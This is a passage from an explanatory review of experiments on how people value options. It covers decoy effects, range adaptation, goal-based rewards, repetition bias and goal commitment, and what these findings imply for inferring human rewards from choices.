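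Researchers have since compared such theories on much larger sets of gambles. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict people's choices. Entrants had data on 90 pairs of gambles, and psychologists' models beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models won. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study of more than 10,000 pairs. They trained neural networks to find the best version of each theory, for example by letting a network learn any value function u while keeping the rule that a gamble is worth Σ pᵢu(xᵢ).

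With all the data, a network with no built-in theory predicted choices better than every existing theory. A model that mixed the classic theories matched it with far less data. The theory-free network, which took both gambles as input together, also beat a network that scored each gamble separately. So how attractive a gamble seemed depended partly on the alternative, even with only two options. A chatbot's reward model, by contrast, scores each answer separately.

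### Mistakes that cost very little

Defenders of a fixed reward can reply that some systematic departures are sensible, given the limits on human thought. *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies* (Christian, Russek and Griffiths, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. In the 1970s the physicist Richard Feynman worked out when a diner should stop trying new dishes and settle on a favourite. Christian and colleagues deciphered his notes and restated the problem with restaurants in place of dishes.

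Suppose that ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best restaurant so far has rating b, and n nights remain. Going back to it every night earns nb. A new restaurant earns ½ tonight on average. The diner can then spend the other n − 1 nights at the better of the two, which has an average rating of (1 + b²)/2. The choices are equally good when

nb = ½ + (n − 1)(1 + b²)/2,

which gives b = √n/(√n + 1). With 28 nights left, she should keep looking until she finds a rating of at least 0.84. With seven left, 0.73 is enough, and on the last night so is 0.5. It is sufficient to consider one new restaurant at a time, because the threshold falls as the nights run out. If another new restaurant isn't worth trying tonight, it won't be tomorrow.

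Christian and colleagues gave 2,520 people one attempt each, with a bonus that depended on their total score. The number of nights was 7, 14 or 28, and the ratings followed one of four distributions, which people could learn from 84 examples. Participants' thresholds fell in a straight line as the share of nights remaining shrank, rather than along the optimal curve. They also explored more on the first few nights than the line predicts. But they set higher thresholds when very good restaurants were more likely, as they should, and scored nearly as much as the optimal strategy would.

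This supports the idea that people use rules that work well and take little mental effort, but an observer who assumed optimal behaviour might misread the early exploration as a taste for novelty. Christian and colleagues suggest that people who had only one attempt were reluctant to commit to the first restaurant they tried.

*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* similarly defends decoy effects as a good use of unreliable information. A shopper may struggle to value each oven, but she can easily see that 35% off is better than 10% off, and that comparison tells her something about the medium Panasonic. *Learning What to Want* proposes instead that people use the menu to infer what kind of situation they are in, and combine the preferences they would have in each possible situation.

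Simonson and Tversky's other results give this defence mixed support. Of the students who had first seen computers on which extra memory was expensive, 52% later chose to pay for more memory, compared with 18% of those who had first seen it sold cheaply. That makes sense if they were learning the going rate. But earlier prices also shifted students' choices between gifts of cash and shopping coupons. After choices in which a coupon cost $5 in cash, 73% picked the gifts with more cash, compared with 47% after choices in which it cost $15. The students could not have learned from those earlier rates how much they would enjoy a book or CD.

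If the defence is right, adding a decoy changes a person's estimate of the reward, while the reward itself stays fixed. The first view would still hold, but only with a human model in which errors depend on which options are available.

| Departure from the standard model | Can noise alone absorb it? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar options compete mainly with each other | Yes, if they share hidden influences | – |
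| The middle option gains on its neighbour | Only with odd rankings | Comparisons between options |
| A decoy raises another option's share | No | Estimates or values that change with the menu |
| One person's preference reverses as rewards draw near | No | Hyperbolic discounting, or doubt about being paid later |
| A preference reverses when all chances shrink equally | No | Distorted probabilities |
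| Stopping thresholds fall in a straight line | No, noise only scatters choices around the line | A simple rule that saves effort |

### Predicting choices without a theory of error

Researchers can train a large model to predict whatever people do, instead of listing departures one by one. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama further trained on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. For participants held out of training, Centaur gave the choices they made an average probability of about 64% (a geometric mean), compared with 57% for specialised psychological models. It beat those models, which included prospect theory, in all but one experiment. It also predicted people better than Llama without the further training did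 in a logical reasoning task unlike anything in the transcripts.

But a model that predicts people's choices well does not necessarily choose as they do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which two slot machines swap their odds halfway through. A model that predicts each person will repeat her last choice will be right on most turns, because the person notices the swap and the model follows her choices. Playing alone, the same model may never switch. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play alone, it adapted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs not at all. In another task, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned about as much as people when it played alone, but Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more turns left.

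Centaur may also rely more on patterns in the answers than on the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always press J. A model that obeyed would have predicted people's choices badly. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks, though it did worse than with the real instructions. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that language models with no special training came close to Centaur's fit on a standard learning task when given a description of the task. The researchers argue that many different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

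*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of language models on data from 208,021 people. Models trained only to predict text nearly always matched human choices better than the assistants built from them. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. One suggested reason is that training for correct answers removes human biases that the original model had picked up. Telling a model a person's age, nationality and questionnaire answers barely improved its predictions of what that person would do.

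An accurate predictor can still help build a better model of human behaviour. Ho and Griffiths describe a study of more than 10 million judgements about what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable crash. The researchers looked for judgements that a neural network predicted well and a simple, readable model did not. They then added the missing factors to the simple model until it predicted the judgements about as well as the network.

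Predicting choices is not enough to identify the reward behind them. Centaur outputs a probability for each choice, which corresponds to the policy π in the Armstrong-Mindermann theorem, and even a perfect copy of π is compatible with every reward function. Suppose a model predicted the microwave choices exactly. With β = 1, its probabilities for two ovens would imply that the Emerson is worth 0.28 more than the medium Panasonic, while its probabilities for three would imply that the Panasonic is worth 0.80 more. To decide which difference, if either, reflects what the students wanted, we would need to know whether the third oven helped them judge the other two or misled them.

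## Does an outcome keep its value when the alternatives change?

The students in the microwave experiment could see every oven as they chose, but alternatives may also have a lasting effect. Someone who learns what a thing is like while something better is available may still value it less after the better thing is gone. This is a form of context-sensitive valuation, in which an outcome's experienced value depends on the alternatives or on the person's current goal. Psychologists test for it by rewarding choices with money or points, so they know which option pays more.

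### Learning apart, choosing together

The standard experiment has two phases. In the learning phase, people see fixed pairs of abstract symbols, choose one from each pair and learn what reward it gives. Each pair is a context, and after a few dozen trials most people know which of its symbols is better. In the transfer phase, the experimenter mixes the pairs, so people choose between symbols they have never seen together, usually without feedback. Someone who had learned the reward for each symbol would pick the one with the higher reward, whichever pair it came from.

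People often value an outcome differently when the alternatives change. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) taught 60 people to choose between symbols in four pairs. In one pair people could win €1, in another they could win 10 cents, and in the other two they could lose those amounts. The better symbol in each pair gave the good result 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, so the worse €1 symbol was worth 25 cents on average and the better 10-cent symbol only 7.5 cents. But in the transfer phase, people chose that 10-cent symbol on 71% of the trials that offered it and that €1 symbol on 41%. They also chose a symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average more often than one that won 2.5 cents.

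Rats show the effect too. Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats* (June 2026) describes an experiment in which rats worked for food and people for money. Both species preferred the better symbol from one pair to the worse symbol from another, even when the latter led to a reward more often.

Choices in the learning phase also hint at rescaling. In *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, 561 people from several countries learned pairs of symbols that differed by 5 points on average and pairs that differed by 0.5. They chose the better symbol about 80% of the time for both. A Boltzmann-rational person who gets 80% right with a gap of 0.5 should, with the same β, make about one error in a million choices with a gap of 5. Some errors must come from people still learning, but that alone would not make the two kinds of pair equally hard.

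### Rescaling to the range

Range adaptation is one explanation. It assumes that people judge each payment by its position between the lowest and highest payments in its context:

rescaled value = (payment − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Suppose the symbols in one pair give 0 and 1 points, and those in another give 2 and 10. The symbol that gives 1 point has a rescaled value of (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, and the symbol that gives 2 has a rescaled value of (2 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0. If the person remembers only these values, she will later prefer the symbol that gives 1 point to the one that gives 2. She will also be indifferent between the symbols that give 1 and 10 points, since each was the best in its pair.

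Rescaling helps while the contexts stay the same. A neuron can fire only up to a maximum rate, so a brain that uses the full range of firing rates for the payments currently possible can tell small payments apart. Rescaling becomes a disadvantage when the contexts mix.

People don't rescale completely. In the model that best fitted the 2018 data, a symbol's value is a weighted average of its rescaled payment, with weight ω, and its actual payment, with weight 1 − ω. Dividing the actual payments in the example by 10 puts both on one scale. With ω = 0.5, the symbol that pays 1 is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the symbol that pays 2 is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The person still prefers the symbol that pays 1 to the one that pays 2, but she now prefers 10 points to 1.

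*The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) compared range adaptation with divisive normalisation in eight experiments with 500 people. Divisive normalisation divides each payment by the total for its set, so adding a third symbol lowers the value of the other two. A payment of 50 would be worth 50/64 = 0.78 alongside one of 14, but only 50/96 = 0.52 alongside 14 and 32. Range adaptation gives it a value of 1 in both cases, because 50 is the best payment in each set. In the transfer phase, people chose the best symbols from sets of three slightly more often than those from pairs, which contradicts divisive normalisation. They were also less likely to choose a symbol that paid 50 if it had been the middle option in a set of 14, 50 and 86 than if it had been the best in its set.

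Simple range adaptation didn't fit all the data, because people valued middle symbols almost as little as the lowest ones. Bavard and Palminteri modelled this by raising the rescaled value to a power, which averaged about 3. With an exponent of 3, a payment halfway up the range counts for 0.5³, or about 13%, of the best payment's value.

### What IRL would infer

Return to the person who rescales completely, and let her choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2. She picks 1 point over 0 on 88% of trials, 10 over 2 on 88%, and 1 over 2 on 88%. She splits her choices evenly between 1 and 10. An observer who knows β and gives each symbol its own reward will infer these values:

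| Points the symbol pays | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This reward function fits all her choices exactly, so nothing in the record suggests a problem. A machine that used it to choose for her would get her 1 point instead of 2, and would toss a coin to choose between 1 point and 10. If she wants points, the coin toss gets her 4.5 fewer on average than choosing the 10. An observer who insisted that reward must rise with payment would avoid this error, but would have to treat her preference for 1 over 2 as a mistake without knowing its cause.

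Her choice of 1 over 2 looks like a mistake even if range adaptation correctly describes what she feels. When the two symbols appear together, the range runs from 1 to 2, so receiving 2 would have a rescaled value of 1 and receiving 1 would have a rescaled value of 0. She chooses based on how the symbols felt in their old pairs, and she would be more satisfied with the one she rejects.

### Reaching a goal as a reward

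Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, proposed a different explanation, based on their view that goals shape rewards. They assume that a person in these experiments has the goal of picking the best option available, and that reaching it is rewarding in itself:

experienced reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × payment,

where the goal signal is 1 if she got the best available outcome and 0 if she didn't. The largest payment again counts as 1. In the example, the symbol that pays 1 always reaches the goal and the symbol that pays 2 never does, so this model gives the same 0.55 and 0.10 as partial range adaptation. The two theories differ about why she prefers the smaller payment, but her choices between these symbols can't tell them apart.

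Molinaro and Collins fitted their model and several others to three existing datasets with 935 people in all. The largest came from an experiment that Bavard and colleagues published in 2021. In the key transfer choice, 800 people chose between a 25% chance of 10 points, worth 2.5 points on average, and a 75% chance of 1 point, worth 0.75. They took the more valuable option only 42% of the time. Another dataset, from James Gold and colleagues, included 47 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The table gives the estimated share of people whose choices each model described best.

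| Dataset | People | Goal model | Range adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavard and colleagues, 2021 | 800 | 34% | 19% |
| Bavard and colleagues, 2018 | 60 | 45% | 52% |
| Gold and colleagues | 75 | 50% | 39% |
| New experiment by Molinaro and Collins | 50 | 83% | 9% |

The first three rows are weak evidence for the goal model because it includes the actual payment, which people care about to some extent, and the range model in this comparison did not. For the 2018 data, the goal model is mathematically identical to the weighted average that Bavard and colleagues had already found to fit best.

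The new experiment is more informative because Molinaro and Collins designed it so that the theories make different predictions. People learned two sets of three symbols, and the symbols in each set gave about 14, 50 and 86 points. Each full set appeared in 20 trials. In another 20 trials, the middle symbol of the first set, M₁, appeared with only the low symbol, so M₁ was the best option. The middle symbol of the second set, M₂, appeared in 20 trials with only the high symbol, so M₂ was never the best option. Range adaptation over the whole set gives both middle symbols a value of (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. The goal model instead predicts that people will prefer M₁.

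They did, on 76% of the trials that offered both. When asked to estimate the symbols' values from 0 to 100, they gave M₁ an average of 56 and M₂ an average of 39. Another 55 people showed the same pattern.

Range adaptation could still explain this if people treated each pairing as a separate context, since M₁ paid more than the other symbol in its pair and M₂ paid less. Molinaro and Collins therefore ran a control experiment with 50 people in which the unavailable symbol and its payment stayed on the screen. The preference remained, although people may still have compared only the symbols they could choose.

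### Choosing out of habit

Another difference between the middle symbols is that people chose M₁ more often, because it was sometimes the best available. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) argues that repetition alone could produce most of the preferences that other researchers attribute to rescaling or goals.

In their model, people learn the actual payments. Each symbol also has a repetition bias b, which moves a fraction η of the way towards 1 when the person chooses that symbol and the same fraction towards 0 when she chooses another from the same context. The Boltzmann rule then applies to the learned payment plus b. Suppose she picks the better symbol in each pair nine times in ten, so that b settles near 0.9 for the better symbol and 0.1 for the worse. With payments divided by 10 again, the symbol that pays 1, the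 better of its pair, totals 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, and the symbol that pays 2, the worse of its pair, totals 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. She therefore prefers the symbol that pays less, although its reward has not changed and she knows what both symbols pay.

Wagner and colleagues tested this with two pairs of symbols. The better symbol in each pair won 70% of the time. In one task, the worse symbol won 50% of the time in the first pair and about 20% in the second. People saw the two pairs equally often, and 73% of them then preferred the second pair's better symbol. This fits all three explanations, because that symbol stood out more and people chose it more often. In another task, the worse symbol in the second pair won 40% of the time, and people saw the first pair 50 times and the second only 30. Rescaling would still lead people to prefer the second pair's better symbol, while repetition would lead them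 to prefer the first pair's. Only 29% of the 49 participants preferred the second pair's better symbol.

The repetition model fitted best in 12 of 15 datasets, nine from new tasks with 351 people and six already published. Molinaro and Collins' goal model fitted best in one of the other three, but the 15 did not include their new experiment. Choosing a symbol repeatedly also gives people more experience with it. Participants' estimates varied less for the symbols they had chosen more often, so some people may have picked the symbol they felt surer about.

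If Wagner and colleagues are right, the preference for 1 point over 2 is an error of habit, which fits the first view, that people pursue a fixed reward and make errors. An observer could then allow for the error by counting past choices.

### Outcomes that matter only because of a goal

Points and money were already valuable to the participants before these experiments began. McDougle and colleagues reported in 2022 that people could also learn from abstract images they had only just started treating as goals, and that these images contributed to value-learning signals in the brain.

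Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, replicated the behavioural finding and asked what makes such learning difficult. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct response produced "+1". In others, each trial began with two abstract images labelled "goal" and "nongoal", and a correct response produced the goal image.

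In the first experiment, 54 people learned better from points than from images, even when a block used only one goal image. The difference was about 0.5 standard deviations, measured on each person's gap between the two conditions. Learning got worse as the number of goal images in a block rose from one to four. People were equally good at pressing a separate key to "collect" the goal image when it appeared, so they hadn't forgotten which image was the goal.

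The second experiment, with 51 people, used eight coloured shapes in each block, four of them goals. In some blocks, a single feature, such as being filled in, identified the goals. In others, people had to combine shape, colour and filling. They learned the keys better when one feature was enough, by about 0.46 standard deviations on the same measure, although they saw each goal equally often in both kinds of block. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people compress the list of goals into a rule, such as "filled shapes are good". Long-term memory can then store the rule, which leaves working memory free for learning the keys. Molinaro and Collins don't yet know how the brain does this.

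These results show that an instruction can turn a meaningless picture into something people learn from, but the person may still have a fixed reward. She may always like getting the answer right, and the goal image tells her when she has. But if an observer assumed that β was the same in every block, poorer learning with four goals would look like weaker interest in the outcome.

### A changed reward or a mistaken memory?

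Someone who prefers M₁ to M₂, although both gave 50 points, may have enjoyed the points more when they were the best outcome available. Or she may have enjoyed both equally and now misremember how many points each gave. In that case, a machine should tell her the true numbers. But if reaching the goal made the same number of points worth more to her, the true numbers would leave out part of what she valued.

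The ratings suggest that people misremember the payments. M₁ and M₂ both paid about 50 points, so people who remembered this but enjoyed M₁ more should have rated both near 50. Participants instead rated M₁ at 56 and M₂ at 39. In Bavard and Palminteri's experiments, people's estimates of the average payments reproduced the pattern of their transfer choices almost perfectly. Someone who believes that M₁ pays more can choose it just because she wants more points. This fits the false beliefs that Evans and colleagues built into their human model. But people may also estimate a symbol's points from how they feel about it, so the ratings aren't conclusive. In *Range-adapting reinforcement learning and memory*, Palminteri lists the nature of these distorted memories among the questions his project aims to answer.

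What people attend to while they learn also affects how much context shapes their valuations. Molinaro and Collins (2023) describe an experiment by William Hayes and Douglas Wedell in which some participants occasionally rated how they felt about the symbols, while others estimated how many points the symbols would give. Context later had less influence on the valuations of those who estimated points. The context effect may also weaken as people get used to mixed pairs. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, about 65% of people favoured one of two equally valuable symbols on their first transfer choice, but the preference was no longer statistically significant over all four choices. If people can partly correct the distortion, they must have kept some record of the actual rewards.

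Attention during a choice is a separate influence. Hayes and Touchard (2026), in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, tracked the eyes of 133 people in two experiments. The longer people looked at a symbol relative to the others, the more likely they were to choose it, and the models that predicted choices best included gaze. But gaze during a choice can't explain distortions that precede it. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos, 2025), 98 people reported the values of three options before choosing among them, and their reports already depended on the context.

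### Do fitted parameters carry over?

To use ω in a human model outside the laboratory, an observer needs it to stay the same from one task to another. Even in the laboratory, its average varies with the design of the experiment. In the 800-person dataset, it was 0.59 when people learned one pair at a time and 0.52 when the pairs alternated. It was 0.60 when people saw what both symbols would have paid and 0.53 when they saw only the result of their own choice. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people can more easily tell whether they have reached the goal when they can see the alternatives.

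Small changes in ω can change the predictions a lot. In the goal model, people prefer a symbol that was always the best in its context to one that never was, unless the second pays more by at least ω/(1 − ω) of the largest payment. At ω = 0.46, the average in the new experiment, the difference must be at least 85% of the largest payment. At ω = 0.56, the average in the 800-person dataset, no payment is large enough.

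Different people took part in each version, so these averages don't show whether someone with a high ω in one task would also have a high ω in another. Bavard and Palminteri came closer to testing this. They fitted each person's learning rates and β to the learning phase and used them to predict the same person's 180 transfer choices. Their results imply that range adaptation assigned the choices people made a geometric mean probability of 52%, or 58% with the adjustment for middle symbols. A coin toss would give 50%. A model that learned actual payments gave only 22%, because it often assigned a high probability to the option the person didn't choose. Rescaling clearly helped, but parameters fitted to one phase were of little use for predicting individual choices in the next, even with the same symbols in the same session.

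### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would vary only the goal. Suppose people learn two sets of symbols, each with symbols worth 14, 50 and 86 points. Whenever the middle symbol of either set appears, it is the only one they can choose, so everyone takes both middle symbols equally often. Before each of these trials, the screen shows a target, which is 40 points for one set and 60 for the other. Hitting the target earns nothing extra. The two middle symbols then have the same points, range and choice history, but only one reaches its target.

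In the transfer phase, people choose between the two middle symbols. Repetition and range adaptation both predict no preference. If people prefer the symbol that hit its target, they may be misremembering the payments. To test this, half of them could see a list of what each symbol pays and have to repeat it correctly before they choose. If the preference disappears in this group, it came from a mistaken memory. If it remains, the experimenter can lower that symbol's payment one point at a time, showing the new amount on the screen, until people switch. The number of points they give up would measure how much value the goal had added.

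## What happens to valuation after a person commits to a goal?

In the experiments on context, a goal could last for a single choice, but a goal like training for a marathon takes months. People often turn down better options that appear along the way. Goal commitment is the tendency to keep to a chosen goal beyond what its present value justifies under the study's reward. The definition refers to the study's reward because an experimenter who pays for points can only show that persistence loses points.

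*The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, describes two ways of measuring commitment. Researchers can offer people the same options before and after they select a goal and see whether their choices change. Or they can fit a model to people's choices and estimate how much extra weight an offer gets because it serves the current goal. The second method gives the size of the effect, but only relative to what the researchers consider good play.

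### Keeping to a goal before paying anything for it

The familiar explanation for this kind of persistence is sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot recover. In prospect theory, losses weigh more than equal gains, so a person may carry on with a failing project in the hope of winning back what she put in, though this explains her persistence only if she has already invested something.

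In *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) tested whether people stick with a goal after learning that it takes more work than the alternative. Adults read four stories, each with two characters or groups in trouble, such as a family of hungry kittens and a family of lost ones. Helping one took more work than helping the other, for example 20 clicks instead of 5. The 29 adults who saw the tasks before deciding whom to help picked the harder task in an average of 1.14 stories. Another 27 decided first and then learned that their choice needed the harder task. They were free to switch, but they took the harder task in an average of 2.89 stories. Children aged four to six, who copied drawings instead of clicking, averaged 1.14 when they saw the tasks first and 2.81 when they decided first.

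People had done no work before the second decision, so they had no loss to recover. The difference in effort was obvious and success was certain, which rules out false hope as an explanation. But being asked "do you want to switch?" might have made people feel that they ought to stay. To test this, a second experiment asked 41 adults that question in all four stories. In two of the stories, they first learned that the characters they had chosen no longer needed help. On average, they kept to the harder task in 0.85 of those two stories and in 1.41 of the two where help was still needed.

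An ordinary preference could explain much of this. Someone who cares more about lost kittens will choose them first, and may think them worth 15 extra clicks. The harder task always went with the favourite among people who chose before seeing the costs, but only about half the time among the others. If people had fixed preferences and made no errors, the second group should have picked the harder task half as often as the first, in 1.45 stories. The actual figure was 1.14, but with groups this small the difference could be chance. Chu and Schulz matched the stories so that about half of people would choose each character, which balances the group but doesn't make each person indifferent. The 0.85 is the best evidence for something more than preference, because caring more about lost kittens is no reason to do extra work once they are safe.

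Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the goals. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp and colleagues (2022) told 192 people on each trial either to pursue reward, with no risk of punishment, or to avoid punishment, with no chance of reward. When told to pursue reward, people often kept avoiding features that had earlier come with punishment but were harmless on that trial. They more readily stopped pursuing reward when told to avoid punishment. If switching goals were equally hard in both directions, this difference would not appear. An observer who did not know the instructions might conclude that people disliked the harmless features for their own sake.

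### The fishing net

Real goals usually involve progress, which changes what a sensible person should do. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, using a game in which players fill a net with octopus, crab or fish over several turns and earn a reward only when the net is full. The net can hold only one kind of seafood, so switching to another means emptying it. The amounts on offer drift from turn to turn and occasionally jump.

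Suppose the net holds 40 and already contains 24 octopus. The octopus offer falls to 2 a turn, while crab rises to 10. If the offers stayed there, finishing with octopus would take another eight turns and starting again with crab would take four, so the player should throw the octopus away.

To find the best choice when offers keep changing, Holton and colleagues used a model that simulates many possible futures and picks whichever option fills the net soonest on average. It described people's choices better than three simpler rules, but people stayed with their goal too long. Holton (2024), in *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit*, her doctoral thesis, sets out the measure. If S is the number of turns that switching would save, then

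log odds of switching = β(S − k),

where k is the person's persistence bias. At k = 0 she is equally likely to stay or switch when the two are equally good. A positive k means that switching has to save k turns before she is as likely to switch as to stay.

The noise in Boltzmann rationality cannot produce a positive k. A lower β makes a player switch too late more often, but also too early more often, so the halfway point stays at zero. All the evidence for commitment in this task is in k, which was well above zero in the 30 healthy adults who played in a brain scanner. It was fairly stable between two sessions and grew as the net filled.

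### Temptation and frustration

A player may give up a goal because the alternatives improve, which Holton and colleagues call temptation, or because her own goal gets worse, which they call frustration. If switching would save four turns in either case, the two should affect her choice equally. As the net filled, both lost influence over people's decisions compared with the model, but temptation lost more. When people had nearly filled a net with octopus, a sharp drop in the octopus on offer could still make them switch, while a large increase in crab had little effect.

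This helps to show what k is made of. Write the log odds of switching as

w₁ × value of the best alternative − w₂ × value of the current goal − c.

A fixed bonus for staying with the goal would raise c and leave both weights unchanged. Holton argues that a bonus can't be the whole explanation, because w₁ fell further than w₂. She favours the explanation that people pay selective attention to their current goal, so good alternatives barely affect the decision.

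A second task tested this directly. After the scan, the same people played again, and before each turn the three sea creatures flashed on the screen for half a second in random places. Players then had to click where each had been, knowing that this had no effect on the fishing. They were faster and more accurate at locating the creature they were collecting, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they had pursued it. People with a larger advantage for the goal creature also had a larger persistence bias in the scanner (rank correlation of 0.50).

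However, accuracy for the other two creatures did not fall over time. People seem to have noticed more about their own goal, but there is no sign in this task that they noticed less about the other two. The correlation also doesn't show whether the increase in attention or in reward came first. People look more at things they value, so a goal that had become more rewarding could have attracted attention, as Holton acknowledges.

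### Patients who switched more readily

In the scanner, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how full the net was, even between decisions. This tracking was stronger in people with a larger persistence bias (a correlation of 0.46) and in those with a larger attention advantage (0.48). In the ventral striatum, a deeper region that responds to reward, signals related to the alternatives' value weakened as the net filled. Those signals did not change significantly in the anterior cingulate cortex, so this region was apparently still tracking the alternatives' value.

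Because correlations like these do not show that the vmPFC causes commitment, Holton and colleagues recruited 26 patients with damage in various parts of the brain, 23 of whom understood and finished the task. They searched the whole brain for areas where damage was associated with lower persistence and found one, in the vmPFC, which was damaged in five patients. Four of those five also had damage at the spot that had tracked progress most strongly in the scans.

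| Group | People | Average persistence bias, k | Average β | Switches to the best alternative in 250 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage at the vmPFC spot | 4 | 2.3 | 0.57 | 37 |
| Damage elsewhere | 19 | 6.1 | 0.51 | 19 |
| Healthy, of similar age | 27 | 5.3 | 0.61 | 20 |

Under the formula above, a healthy person with the average scores switches 31% of the time when switching would save four turns, and a vmPFC patient with the average scores switches 72% of the time. The values of β hardly differ, so the patients were not simply choosing at random. The five patients also filled a net about 0.8 turns sooner than patients with damage elsewhere. They were 0.3 turns faster than the healthy group, but that difference was not statistically significant. The search had picked out those five for their low persistence, in a game where persistence wastes turns, so Holton repeated the comparison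 with only the four chosen from the scans. Those four were also faster than the other patients.

Only four patients had vmPFC damage, and the attention test could not show whether such damage removes the advantage for the goal creature, because patients with damage elsewhere showed no advantage either. The four patients do show that someone can understand the game, want the payment and play well with much less commitment than usual. This makes it harder to argue that commitment was a hidden part of good play. Healthy people may still have got something from finishing the net they had started that the patients did not.

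### Momentum

Switching in the fishing game destroys everything in the net, so reluctance to accept losses may explain part of the bias. In *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O’Doherty, 2025), players kept their progress when they switched. They collected tokens in three suits, earned points for each set of seven they completed, and could return to an unfinished suit later. One suit was easier to collect than the others in each block of 30 rounds, and the easy suit changed with each new block. In some blocks, the easy suit's cards gave a token 80% of the time and the other suits' cards 20%.

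People still leaned towards whichever suit was furthest along, and they completed fewer suits than a planner that aimed for the one it could finish soonest. Telling them how large the difference in chances was, but not which suit it favoured, reduced the bias without removing it. They also went back to a nearly finished suit after leaving it, which a simple reluctance to switch would not explain.

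Aenugu and O’Doherty propose that people value a goal by its momentum:

momentum = progress so far × current rate of progress.

Progress is the fraction of a suit's tokens already collected. Suppose one suit has five of its seven tokens and a 20% chance of gaining another each round, while a second has one token and an 80% chance. The first needs two more tokens, which takes ten rounds on average, and the second needs six, which takes 7.5, so a planner chooses the second. But momentum, which is progress multiplied by the chance of gaining a token, is 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the first and 1/7 × 0.8 = 0.11 for the second, so a person who goes by momentum chooses the first.

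In the full model, people also have to learn the rate, and they learn it slowly. The value of a goal is Q = vm + b, where m is the fraction completed, v is the learned rate and b is a general liking for that goal. After each round the person compares the goal's new value, discounted by γ, with its old one,

δ = γQ(new) − Q(old),

and then adds αδm to v and αδ to b, where α is a learning rate. Take a suit with five of seven tokens, v = 0.8 and b = 0, so that Q = 0.57. A new block begins, the suit becomes hard to collect, and no token arrives. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.4, the goal's value falls to 0.54, a drop of 6%. A planner with the same learning rate would cut its estimate of the chance of a token from 80% to 48% after that one failure. Momentum therefore keeps a person going for some time after her prospects have changed.

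The momentum model was compared with three main alternatives. The first assumed that people plan ahead but learn the chances imperfectly. The second combined planning with a preference for whichever suit had made the most progress, and the third assumed that people look for the easiest suit and stick to it. All four models included a penalty for switching and a tendency to repeat past goals, so momentum could improve the fit only by explaining persistence that those two factors did not. The momentum model fitted best overall in each of four experiments, which had between 39 and 67 people each. The third alternative fitted some individuals better, especially those who knew how large the difference in chances was. The momentum model fitted better than this alternative for 72% of people in the first experiment, but for 58% of people who had that extra information.

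The planning model also reproduced the main patterns in the first two experiments reasonably well, so the fourth experiment used suits of different lengths. A suit with two of four tokens and a suit with six of eight both need two more, but the first is half complete and the second is three-quarters complete. The momentum model again fitted people's choices best, although it did not fully capture how rarely they chose the middle-length suit when the chances were close.

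Momentum can be read as a rule of thumb for someone who only wants points. In simulations where the chances drifted gradually, following this rule earned nearly as many points as planning, with less calculation. The rule did badly when the chances reversed suddenly, as they did in the experiment.

### Four readings of the same persistence

The simplest interpretation is that commitment is a bias people would be better off without, since it cost them money in both games.

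A second explanation is that commitment saves mental effort. Someone who has decided to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe in the shop. In their review, Holton and colleagues point out that a general dislike of changing plans cannot be the full explanation, because people readily change their methods. If the shop has no lasagne sheets, they may drive to another shop instead of cooking something else. Commitment could also save very little effort in the story about the kittens, because a glance at the screen showed which task was easier.

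Commitment may instead protect people from temptation. Alice, who set out for the café but gave in at the doughnut shop, would have had a better lunch if she had refused to reconsider. Some philosophers call this refusal rational because it stops people from reconsidering a good decision at a bad moment. One study found that reminding people of a goal, such as studying, made them slower to recognise words for related temptations, such as "basketball". But the crab in the fishing game was a faster way to earn the same payment, not a temptation of this kind. If this explanation is right, the players were applying a useful habit in the wrong setting.

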